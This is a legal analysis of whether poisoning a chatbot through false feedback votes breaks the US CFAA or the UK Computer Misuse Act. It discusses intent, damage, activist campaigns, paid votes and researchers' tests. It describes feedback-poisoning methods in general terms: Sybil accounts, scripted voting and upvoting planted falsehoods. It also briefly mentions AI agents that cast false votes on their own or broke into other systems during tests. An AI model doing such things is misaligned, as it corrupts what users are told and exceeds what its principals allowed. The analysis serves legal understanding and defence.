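Siva Kumar and colleagues make the clearest argument that feedback poisoning breaks the law. They consider a paying customer of an image-recognition service who corrupts the model through its feedback channel. In their view, the customer's inputs are probably code or commands, and the corrupted model has lost integrity or availability. They call this a prima facie violation, meaning that it appears to meet the legal requirements unless the defendant shows otherwise. They compare eight kinds of attack and mark three, including poisoning, as definite violations of the transmission provision.

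Their argument is only a few sentences long and doesn't consider whether a developer who asks for feedback has authorized the resulting change. They are also inconsistent about what counts as damage, saying that tricking a model into a wrong answer doesn't damage it but that making it perform an unintended task does, although neither attack has to change the model's weights. Poisoning is a stronger case for damage than either because it does change the weights.

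Albert and colleagues offer a more useful test. They think an attack is more likely to count as damage if its effects last or reach other users, for example by making the model give them misinformation. They were writing about prompt injection, but feedback poisoning fits their test better because its purpose is to change what other people see.

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) argue both sides of a hypothetical case. A start-up asks internet users to rate behaviour as risky or cautious, and trains a credit-scoring model on the ratings. Teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rate them all as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, then gets a loan and fails to repay it. The teenagers have arguably planted a hidden flaw in the model, as a hacker might, but they have also used the system as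 the start-up invited them to.

To support the teenagers' side, Calo and colleagues cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but found no CFAA violation, because he hadn't circumvented any security. The case is a weak answer to the transmission provision, because circumventing security bears on whether access was authorized, and that provision doesn't require unauthorized access. In a hypothetical by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, an employee overwhelms the company's web server with requests. The access is authorized because the server accepts every request, as its designers intended, but Kerr says the employee could still be prosecuted for the damage. Votes can likewise make a learning system worse even if it processes every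 one correctly.

It is harder to decide what counts as impairing a model's integrity. Some courts look for destroyed or corrupted files, or for data that has become less complete or usable. A chatbot that repeats one false claim still has all its files and still answers every question, so a defendant could argue that nothing is missing or unusable. In *United States v. Yucel* (2015), a federal court in New York used a wider definition, under which a system is damaged if it no longer works as it did when the owner got it and "has an unwanted characteristic". A planted falsehood or a tendency to write insecure code is an unwanted characteristic.

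But that definition is awkward for a model that is meant to keep changing. A system that updates every five hours soon stops working as it did when it was new, even if every user is honest. It would be fairer to compare the altered model with the one that honest feedback alone would have produced. Retraining without the suspect votes estimates that model and helps to prove that the votes caused the change. Albert and colleagues warn that proving the cause may be difficult, because AI systems also develop unexpected behaviour without being attacked.

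A defendant could also say that a vote is only an opinion, and an opinion can't corrupt anything. This is most convincing on matters of taste. If users say they prefer short answers and the model starts giving short answers, it's hard to call the model impaired, even if they were lying. It is less convincing when the feedback rewards something demonstrably wrong. Applied to feedback, the different readings of "damage" suggest roughly these results:

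| Effect of the false feedback | What it impairs | Strength of the argument for damage |
|---|---|---|
| So many reports arrive that the system can't process genuine ones | Availability | Strong, because Pulte's complaint was similar |
| A spam filter starts letting through one group's spam | Integrity | Fairly strong |
| A coding assistant starts leaving out a security check | Integrity | Fairly strong |
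| A chatbot starts repeating a false claim about a company | Integrity | Arguable |
| A chatbot recommends one good product slightly more often than another | Integrity, if anything | Weak |
| A filter discards the votes before training | Nothing | None, although an attempt can also be a crime |

Click fraud raises a similar problem. Someone who repeatedly clicks on a competitor's adverts can use up the competitor's budget while the advertising system counts every click correctly. Wasting money doesn't in itself impair data or a system. An advertiser would have a better argument if the clicks had made its adverts disappear, or if a model that chooses where to show adverts had learned from the false clicks.

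A defendant might also rely on the defence's argument in *United States v. Zeng* and say that a developer who can restore last week's model from a saved checkpoint has suffered no damage. Prosecutors in that case charged a former employee of a games company with damaging his work laptop by erasing its contents. They argued that any intentional deletion was damage, even if the information had no value or the deletion wasn't permanent. The defence replied that the government had to prove the company couldn't get the information elsewhere. Foley & Lardner's *Press Delete, Go Directly to Jail?* (2018) reports that the judge asked whether the government's theory made its lawyer queasy, then acquitted the defendant without giving reasons. But the Sixth Circuit thought Pulte had alleged damage even though its systems recovered once the messages stopped.

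Free speech concerns could lead courts to read the provision more narrowly. Albert and colleagues think judges may take a First Amendment defence more seriously when the defendant wrote in English rather than code. A court could avoid the constitutional question by deciding that ordinary language isn't the kind of "information" the provision covers. But courts allow more regulation of speech that works like a machine instruction. A script that casts thousands of votes also expresses very little, so it would have a much weaker claim to protection than written complaints from real people.

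### Permission to vote and permission to cause damage

An operator who puts a voting button under every answer gives users permission to vote, but liability under the transmission provision depends on whether they had permission to cause damage. The most useful decision on this distinction is the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017).

Michael Thomas managed information technology at ClickMotive, a company that hosted software and web pages. Upset that the company had fired a friend, he spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files, disabling backups and changing a setting that would later stop employees from working remotely. Fixing the damage cost ClickMotive over $130,000. Thomas argued that his job included deleting files and taking systems offline, so none of the damage could be "without authorization".

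The Fifth Circuit upheld Thomas's conviction, holding that the provision applies whenever a person lacked permission for "that particular act of damage", even if they were allowed to impair the system in other ways at other times. Thomas had relied on decisions about access, including one in which the Sixth Circuit said that someone "without authorization" has no right to use the computer at all. The Fifth Circuit refused to apply that reasoning to damage. It suggested looking at the "expected norms of intended use" where the limits of permission are unclear.

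By this reasoning, permission to give feedback doesn't include permission to corrupt the model. A developer that asks whether an answer was helpful is inviting users to give their own reaction, which may be mistaken, careless or unusual. Users go beyond that invitation when they approve a statement they know to be false so that the model will repeat it to strangers. It would also be odd for a developer to authorize someone to make its product worse, and the Fifth Circuit made much the same point about employers.

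But Thomas's case was far easier, because no reasonable employee could have thought he was allowed to sabotage the backups, whereas the norms of voting on a chatbot's answers are loose. People vote as a joke, to test the system or to protest against the company. Developers know this. Han and colleagues at Meta acknowledged that some feedback was adversarial and trained on it anyway. A defendant could argue that this shows acceptance, although knowing that people misbehave isn't the same as allowing it. The Thomas decision also binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

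An operator can strengthen its position by stating clearly what feedback is for and forbidding coordinated false votes and multiple accounts. The rules don't have to anticipate every method of abuse. ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, only general ones against interfering with its business or destroying its assets. Breaking the rules still wouldn't prove damage, since someone who opens a second account and votes honestly from both may not harm the model.

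### What *Van Buren* settled about access

Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether people "exceed authorized access" when they use a computer for a forbidden purpose. Under the broader view, breaking a website's terms of service could be enough. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that feedback poisoning might also be an access offence under that view, because terms of service often forbid users to interfere with a service. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower view.

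In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The Court described this as asking whether the gates are up or down. The case involved a police officer who had searched a police database to sell the information. Because he was allowed to use the database, his improper purpose didn't make the search a crime under the CFAA.

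Someone with a valid chatbot account is allowed to access the service, so casting dishonest votes probably isn't an access offence, even if the terms of service forbid it. Using other people's passwords to change their votes would be different, because the user isn't allowed into those accounts. The law is less clear on users who return after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that the defendant violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. That decision came before *Van Buren*, and it may be harder to apply to a service on which anyone can open an account.

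Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) argues that the access rules reach further into AI systems. Developers use code to restrict what a chatbot will write, and on this view someone who deliberately uses prompt injection to get around the restriction has gone through a closed gate. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input box to reach restricted data. Kerr regards SQL injection as illegal, but he also distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps", and Kilovaty accepts that it's hard to say which an AI system's content restrictions are.

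Albert and colleagues find support for both sides in *Van Buren*. Some passages suggest that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering a forbidden part of the computer. An attacker who only types into the prompt box hasn't done that, and is more like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining the forbidden information is enough. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* concludes that, under the stricter first reading, some attacks using hidden instructions could succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access.

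Even if Kilovaty is right, the argument wouldn't cover most feedback poisoning. Hillel and colleagues prompted a chatbot to choose between two statements, which doesn't bypass any restriction, and anyone may press the button to vote. The argument would matter more if the attacker used a jailbreak to get a forbidden answer before upvoting it. A court might also have to decide whether a CAPTCHA or a limit on votes is a barrier to access or only slows users down.

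### The $5,000 threshold and civil suits

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a CFAA violation can sue only if the case involves one of five kinds of harm. The usual one is a total loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can be spread over several victims. The U.S. Code defines loss as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring the system. If two engineers spend 40 hours each investigating false votes and their time costs $75 an hour, the loss is $6,000. The computing cost of retraining from a clean checkpoint should count too. Lost revenue counts only if it resulted from an interruption of service, so a developer whose chatbot stayed online may not be able to count the revenue lost when customers left.

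Courts disagree about whether the cost of an investigation counts as a loss when the computer itself wasn't harmed. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court remarked that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. Several lower courts then dismissed claims in which the only loss was the cost of an investigation. In 2024, for example, a federal judge in Northern California dismissed X's CFAA claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate because X's internal costs and lost advertising revenue didn't involve harm to its computers.

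The Tenth Circuit, which covers Utah, Colorado and four other states, took the opposite view in January 2026. In *Moxie Pest Control v. Nielsen*, pest-control companies alleged that a competitor had bribed their sales representatives to hand over password-protected sales data. The companies said they had spent more than $5,000 investigating, and the court held that this was a qualifying loss even without technological harm. McCarthy, in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, objects that companies can now create the required loss by paying for an investigation. A New Jersey court went further in March 2026 and accepted 25 hours of work by a plaintiff who had no lawyer as a loss.

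*Moxie* makes the threshold easier to reach, but the transmission provision still separately requires damage. The court in *Moxie* treated using a stolen password as a violation in itself. In a case about false votes, the operator would also have to prove that the votes had impaired the model. A company that spent $50,000 investigating suspicious votes and found no effect on the model would have a loss, at least in the Tenth Circuit, but no completed violation of the transmission provision.

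Operators elsewhere should keep more detailed records than *Moxie* requires. McCarthy describes courts that want to know what investigators did, why it was necessary and how it related to harm to the computer. A log entry such as "40 hours testing checkpoints for the false dosage, found in versions 61 to 74" is much better evidence than an invoice for "forensic services".

The other four kinds of harm, which don't require a $5,000 loss, are an actual or potential effect on someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. False feedback that changed a medical chatbot's advice about doses could therefore lead to a suit even if repairing the chatbot cost less than $5,000. When the only qualifying harm is the $5,000 loss, the plaintiff can recover only economic damages. A court can also order the defendant to stop. The plaintiff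 has two years to sue from the act or from the discovery of the damage. The discovery date matters because a planted falsehood can go unnoticed for months.

A first offence under the transmission provision normally carries up to one year in prison, but up to ten if it causes one of the same five harms or affects at least ten protected computers within a year. If a developer copies a poisoned model to many servers, prosecutors could argue that the offence meets the ten-computer test, although the developer, not the attacker, would have made those copies.

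Users who relied on the poisoned model might also sue the attacker if they can show a qualifying loss. They can't use the CFAA to sue the developer for negligent software design, because the law expressly rules out such claims.

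## Judging intent, from honest complaint to sabotage

Whether false feedback breaks the CFAA often depends on what the user was trying to do. Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences, and the U.S. Code gives each its own rule about access and state of mind:

| Provision | Access to the computer | State of mind about the damage | Longest prison term for a typical first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
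| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Authorized or not | Intentional | 1 year, or 10 if it causes a listed harm |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional and without authorization | Reckless | 1 year, or 5 if it causes a listed harm |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional and without authorization | Any, even if the damage was an accident | 1 year |

The listed harms include a loss of $5,000 and a threat to public health. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway.

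An ordinary user has permission to use the service, so only the first provision can apply. Someone who carelessly upvotes a wrong answer from their own account commits no offence under § 1030(a)(5), however much harm the vote does. If the same person had logged in with a stolen password, the third provision could apply even though they never meant to change the model.

The transmission provision also requires that the person knowingly caused the transmission, which is easier to prove for a vote than for implicit feedback.

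Once a prosecutor has proved intentional damage, recklessness can still increase the sentence. The maximum rises to 20 years if the offender recklessly causes serious injury, and to life in prison if the offender recklessly causes death. A person who deliberately taught a medical chatbot a false dose, without wanting to hurt anyone, could face these penalties if a patient took that dose and was seriously injured or died.

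### From a plausible claim to a conviction

The trial judge in the Pulte case dismissed the company's claim because Pulte hadn't alleged that the union knew its calls and emails would harm the computers. The Sixth Circuit thought this standard was too strict. It held that Pulte had to allege a "conscious purpose of causing damage" in the CFAA's sense of the word, but that this didn't require "perfect knowledge" of the consequences. Five allegations were enough:

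1. The union told its members to send thousands of emails to three particular executives.
2. Many of the emails came from the union's own server.
3. The union urged its members to "fight back" after Pulte fired several employees.
4. It used an auto-dialling service to make a large number of calls.
5. Some of the messages contained threats and obscenities.

These are all indirect evidence of what the union's leaders thought about Pulte's computers. The court inferred a purpose from their methods and language. It also noted that the union claimed to be recruiting Pulte's employees but couldn't explain how flooding executives and sales offices would help. An operator can also compare a group's explanation with its conduct. If a group claims to be correcting a chatbot's mistakes about a company but also downvotes the correct answers, the two don't match.

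The user's purpose must be to impair data or a system, so wanting to hurt a company isn't enough. A customer who thinks votes only produce a satisfaction score for managers can't be trying to corrupt a model with them. This defence is less believable from users of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies publish notices that feedback may be used for training.

The judges let Pulte's claim past the first stage, before any trial, because sabotage explained the union's conduct at least as well as recruitment did. To win at a civil trial, a plaintiff has to show that sabotage is the more likely explanation. In a criminal trial, prosecutors have to prove sabotage beyond reasonable doubt, so two equally plausible explanations should lead to an acquittal.

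The first stage can be even easier. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, in which a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage Porsche hadn't intended. Such decisions are little comfort to operators, since a claim that survives the first stage can still fail for lack of proof.

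The Third Circuit's *United States v. Carlson* (2006) shows what can persuade a jury of intent. Allan Carlson, a fan of the Philadelphia Phillies baseball team, sent thousands of emails to the club and to journalists, often under false names. In one batch, he sent more than 5,000 messages titled "Sign JASON GIAMBI" to a single inbox. He said he wanted to inform people about the club's bad management and start a conversation. He admitted he knew the flood would keep the recipient from reading other emails, but claimed he had expected this to last only a few minutes.

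The judge told the jury that a person acts intentionally when the result is their "conscious objective", and that jurors could infer this from words, actions and circumstances. The jury convicted Carlson, and he was sentenced to 48 months for computer and identity fraud. The appeals court upheld the verdict, partly because someone who knew how to harvest addresses, forge senders and send mass emails could be expected to understand the effects. The court asked only whether a reasonable jury could have found that he acted intentionally, so another jury might have believed Carlson.

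Intent is harder to judge from feedback than from a flood of email. Most people know that an inbox can fill up, but few know how many votes it takes to change a chatbot, or whether their votes are used in training at all. A user's technical knowledge would therefore be important evidence. A machine-learning engineer who cast 200 carefully designed votes would find it harder to claim ignorance than a teenager who copied a prompt from a message board.

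### Evidence that shows purpose

A written plan is the best evidence of intent, especially if it describes both the false answer and the hope that the model will repeat it to others. Plans can also help the defence. A group's instructions to read each answer and vote honestly suggest a campaign of criticism, even if thousands of people take part.

Voting by script shows that nobody was reacting to the answers, and makes it hard to claim that the votes came from a moment's frustration. But researchers use scripts too. A script that records the results and stops after a set number of votes looks more like an experiment than one that keeps running for months.

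AI agents complicate this evidence, because a user might tell an agent to "get our product recommended more often" and never mention votes. Masnick (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might* that an appeals court held in August that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. That holding doesn't settle whether the person intended the damage. The answer is easy if the user told the agent to cast false votes, but if the agent chose to do so on its own, the user may not have intended any damage, at least the first time.

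Lawyers are having the same argument about AI companies whose agents broke into other firms' systems during tests in 2026. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who says he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argues that a company can't claim ignorance after several such incidents. Knowing that an agent might do something isn't the same as intending it, but a marketer who saw an agent cast false votes and left it running would have a much weaker defence.

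False accounts are good evidence of deception. Somebody who poses as 50 unconnected users presumably wants the operator to count 50 opinions instead of one. A second account is much weaker evidence, because people often keep separate accounts for work and home, or use a false name for privacy.

The pattern of votes can also rule out innocent explanations. Suppose a user votes on 20 answers in which the model chose between a truth and a falsehood, as in the attack by Hillel and colleagues. If the user voted carelessly at random, the chance of favouring the falsehood every time would be

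$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

This makes carelessness very unlikely, though an operator who searches the records of several million users should expect to find a few such patterns by chance. It also doesn't show whether the user was a saboteur, a joker or a researcher.

Continuing after a warning is useful evidence of intent, provided that the warning was received. Four days after the campaign began, Pulte's lawyer sent the union a letter asking it to stop, and the company sued less than 48 hours later. The Sixth Circuit gave five reasons for finding intent, but didn't include the fact that the messages continued after the letter. When Pulte asked for an order to stop the messages, the judges criticised the company for suing without checking that the union had received the letter.

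A warning can also change which offence applies. Under the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, which guides federal prosecutors, breaking a website's terms doesn't automatically end a person's permission to use it. But the department treats people as unauthorized once they have received and understood a clear written notice that revokes their access. Someone who then returns and votes carelessly might face a charge based on recklessness. An operator seeking this effect should close the account and tell the user they may no longer use the service, because only asking for fairer votes leaves the permission in place. Courts might not follow the department's view.

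### Honest, careless and joking users

Suppose a translator gives a thumbs-down to every answer a chatbot writes in Hungarian and calls each one "useless rubbish". A user who honestly dislikes an answer is asking for a better one, so the translator's purpose is not to damage the model, even if they are wrong about Hungarian grammar and the model gets worse. The chatbot's developer could argue that someone this angry wants to hurt the company, and that the votes change the model, but developers collect votes in order to change the model. The translator would be at risk only if they started downvoting answers they knew were good.

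A careless vote is also safe under the transmission provision. The Third Circuit defines an intentional act as one done deliberately and not by accident, and it applied this definition to the result. Prosecutors had to prove that Carlson deliberately caused the impairment, not just that he deliberately sent the emails. So if a user upvotes a wrong medicine dose because the answer was quick and polite, a plaintiff would have to show more than that the user pressed the button on purpose.

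Someone who clicks at random to earn a reward for each rating is a closer case, because they may know that random ratings make the model worse. This is reckless, but they aren't trying to make the model worse, since they would be just as happy if the developer threw the ratings away.

Jokes are harder to judge. Suppose some friends repeatedly upvote a chatbot's claim that a living politician has died of rabies, much as the Reddit group planted that story on the web. They can say they only wanted to laugh, never thought a few votes would matter, and chose a story too silly for anyone to believe. Their opponents can reply that the joke only works if the chatbot tells the story to strangers. A person can damage something on purpose for fun, and the CFAA doesn't require malice.

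The outcome should therefore depend on what the friends hoped would happen after they voted. They probably had the purpose if they checked every new version of the model and cast more votes until strangers saw the story, but probably not if they shared a screenshot and forgot about it. Whether one absurd answer counts as damage is a separate question, and many prosecutors would give such a case low priority.

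### Protest and civil disobedience

Intent is easier to prove in an activist campaign to make a model useless than in the other five cases, because the campaign's members often announce their purpose. The people behind Poison Fountain, for example, publish corrupted data and say on their website that they want to inflict damage on AI systems. If they also cast false votes, a prosecutor could quote that statement as evidence of intent.

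The activists' best defence is that they are expressing an opinion. Suppose 5,000 artists each use one account under their own name to downvote a chatbot's poems, because they think a company shouldn't train a model on their work without permission. Even if each artist sincerely believes that the poems are bad for the world, a downvote is dishonest if the button is for rating helpfulness and the artist privately considers the answer excellent. The artists would have a stronger defence if they wrote their objection in the comment box, where the company could recognise it as a protest and leave it out of training.

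A good motive doesn't rule out intent to cause damage. In March 2014 Martin Gottesfeld and others flooded the networks of Boston Children's Hospital and a care centre with traffic because both had a role in caring for a girl at the centre of a custody dispute. The two institutions lost their internet service for three to four weeks. A jury convicted Gottesfeld of intentionally damaging protected computers and of conspiracy, and he was sentenced to 121 months (*United States v. Gottesfeld*, First Circuit, 2021). His argument that he was protecting the girl failed, as the title of The Volokh Conspiracy's *No "Defense of Others" Defense in Justina Pelletier Hospital Hacking Case* indicates. Because the attack put patients at risk, the sentence is a poor guide to the punishment for a voting campaign, but the same reasoning about motive would apply.

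Some people defend such protests while accepting that they may be illegal. Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University in Australia discussed this in an April 2026 article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished as *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026). They compare data poisoning with earlier sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in sugar bowls. They argue that poisoning might be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies threaten people's work, privacy or safety with the state's approval. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that civil disobedience, though illegal by definition, could help to stabilise a constitutional system.

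They also give a strong argument against it. People trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model may harm its users before it harms its maker. This objection is especially serious for a targeted attack, which gives users no reason to be suspicious. Rawls also thought that civil disobedience should be public. A campaign that uses Sybil accounts to hide who is behind it does not meet that condition, but artists who vote under their own names and explain why come much closer to meeting it.

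Their examples include artists who use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade to alter their own pictures so that AI companies can't easily train on them. This differs from false voting because the artist changes their own work and may hope that no company takes it, while the voter sends false information straight to the developer.

Unions have some extra protection in labour disputes. Pulte's case came from one, so federal law required the company to make every reasonable effort to settle before a court could order the union to stop. Pulte hadn't done so, and the court refused its request for an early order even though its CFAA claim survived. If a union organised false votes against an AI company during a labour dispute, the company might also have to negotiate before it could get such an order.

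### Organisers and participants

The transmission provision covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a transmission, so it can cover an organiser who never casts a vote. In the Pulte case, the union was the defendant even though its members sent the emails and an outside company made the calls. Organisers are also more likely than participants to leave evidence of their purpose, because they have to explain the plan to everyone else.

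Participants' intent needs to be judged separately from the organiser's. Suppose an organiser tells 500 people that a chatbot's answer about a charity is false, while knowing that it is true. They believe the organiser and downvote the answer. They have made an honest mistake, but the organiser has used their votes to corrupt the model. If 50 of them knew the truth and agreed to help, those 50 could be part of a conspiracy, even though no single vote would have changed anything.

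The CFAA punishes conspiracy and attempts as well as completed offences. An attempt carries the same maximum sentence as the completed offence, and prosecutors can count the harm it would have caused if it had succeeded. So if an operator's filter discarded 10,000 votes that would have caused a $5,000 loss, the attacker couldn't use that as a defence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the attacker meant to cause damage and had gone beyond talk. Joining an online group, or reading its posts, isn't an agreement to do what the posts suggest.

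The First Amendment protects someone who argues in general terms that people should sabotage AI, but gives less protection to someone who tells supporters which false answer to upvote and when to start. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Fullmer* (2009) concerned animal-rights activists who used a website to coordinate "virtual sit-ins", in which supporters overwhelmed a company's website and email. The court found that posts scheduling these attacks weren't protected speech, because they encouraged unlawful action that was imminent and likely. The activists were convicted under other laws, not the CFAA's transmission provision. A voting campaign would also be harder to call unlawful than an attack that shuts down a website, so its organiser would have more room to argue that they were only encouraging criticism.

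### Paid votes for a competitor

A company that hires 200 people to downvote a chatbot's recommendations of a competitor has probably left records of payments and instructions. Instructions to use false names and vote without reading the answers would be strong evidence that the company did not want honest feedback.

The company could still deny any purpose to cause damage. It might argue that it wanted to sell more products and needed a chatbot that worked well enough for customers to trust. This defence is fairly strong if the rival products are equally good, because a small change in which one the model recommends may not be damage at all. It is weak if the company's product is worse or unsafe, because the plan then depends on making the model give bad advice, and the damage is the means to the profit rather than an accidental side effect.

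Wire fraud may be a better charge. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1343, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant schemed to get money or property through false statements and used an interstate electronic communication to help carry out the scheme. They don't have to prove that the votes impaired a computer. The law is especially well suited to a fraudster who teaches a chatbot to recommend a worthless investment, but poorly suited to activists and jokers, who usually aren't after anyone's money.

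### Security researchers

A researcher might cast 200 votes for a false claim on a live chatbot to see whether it will repeat the claim. This test is legally risky because the researcher, despite a good motive, has the conscious purpose of making the model say something false. The best defence is that the researcher wanted to measure a weakness, not to impair the service. This defence would be more convincing if the claim concerned an invented animal that nobody else would ask about, and if the researcher stopped as soon as the effect was clear and reported it.

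In 2022 the Justice Department directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant accessed a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, acted in a way designed to avoid harm, and used the results mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner isn't acting in good faith.

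The policy's rules about access don't mention the transmission provision, but its advice on research applies to CFAA prosecutions in general, so that advice should cover a careful test of feedback poisoning. It might not cover a careless test, such as teaching a chatbot a false medicine dose, because the researcher would have trouble arguing that the test was designed to avoid harm.

The policy still seemed to be in force in late 2026. The department's manual is dated May 2022, and Johnson cited it as the current rule in October 2026. But the policy doesn't give researchers a right they can enforce in court. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it also doesn't affect civil suits or state law. New state laws may not help much. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state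 bills on advanced AI and found that none protected security research done with an AI model's help.

It is also unclear how much AI research counts as security research. HackerOne, a company that connects researchers with firms that want their systems tested, asked the department for more guidance. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing whether false votes can plant insecure code looks like security research, but the term might not cover a study of whether honest votes make a chatbot flatter people.

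In January 2026 HackerOne introduced its own agreement, described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized AI research and to support researchers if somebody else does. Such promises can't bind prosecutors, and individual companies' terms may be narrow. Anthropic, for example, expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability exists, and to avoid harmful actions such as deleting data. Planting a falsehood in a model that millions of people use could easily exceed those limits.

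The safest course is to get the operator's written permission, because damage that the operator has authorized doesn't violate the transmission provision. Researchers can also train their own copy of an open model on simulated votes, as Hillel and colleagues did, so that the result doesn't affect anyone outside the experiment.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It cites the CFAA and the federal laws on wire fraud and identity fraud.

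The order is mainly about people who use AI as a weapon, and it doesn't mention false feedback or poisoned training data. It would cover someone who used AI agents to cast thousands of false votes, if the votes caused damage illegally. It fits a thousand people voting by hand less well, although a prosecutor might argue that they also used AI, because they got the chatbot to write the falsehood before they upvoted it. Prosecutors could bring charges under the CFAA in either case without the order.

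The order creates no new offence and doesn't lower the standard of intent, so conduct that was legal in May 2026 was still legal in July. Cohen and colleagues, writing about AI agents that break into computers, overstate its effect when they suggest that companies may now face liability that didn't exist a few months earlier. The order may make a prosecution more likely, but an operator can't use it to demand one, because it expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it.

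### Contract terms and British law

An operator can often respond to false votes without proving a crime. Tanner and her colleagues think interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. A breach of contract doesn't usually require intent, so the operator could close the accounts of careless users as well as saboteurs. Recovering damages is harder, because the operator has to show what the breach cost and find the person responsible.

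British law covers more states of mind than the CFAA. Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who does an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and who either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it. It also covers impairing the operation of a program or the reliability of data, which describes a poisoned model better than the CFAA's word "damage". The offence carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that any impairment happened.

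A user with a valid account could therefore commit the British offence through recklessness alone, as long as they knew they had no permission to cast such votes. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer, and an English court held that a company which accepts emails doesn't consent to ones sent to disrupt its system. An operator could make the same argument about votes, particularly if its terms clearly forbid false ones.

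The laws that fit each case best, apart from the CFAA, are:

| Case | Other law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh but honest rating | None | The user did what the operator asked |
| Careless false rating | Contract | One vote causes little measurable loss |
| Joke | Contract, and section 3 in Britain | Proving that the joker knew the votes were unauthorised |
| Activist campaign | Contract, and section 3 in Britain | Separating false votes from sincere protest |
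| Competitor's paid accounts | Wire fraud and contract, and section 3 in Britain | Tracing the payments and proving a scheme to get money |
| Researcher's test | Contract, and section 3 in Britain | Deciding whether the operator's research terms allowed it |
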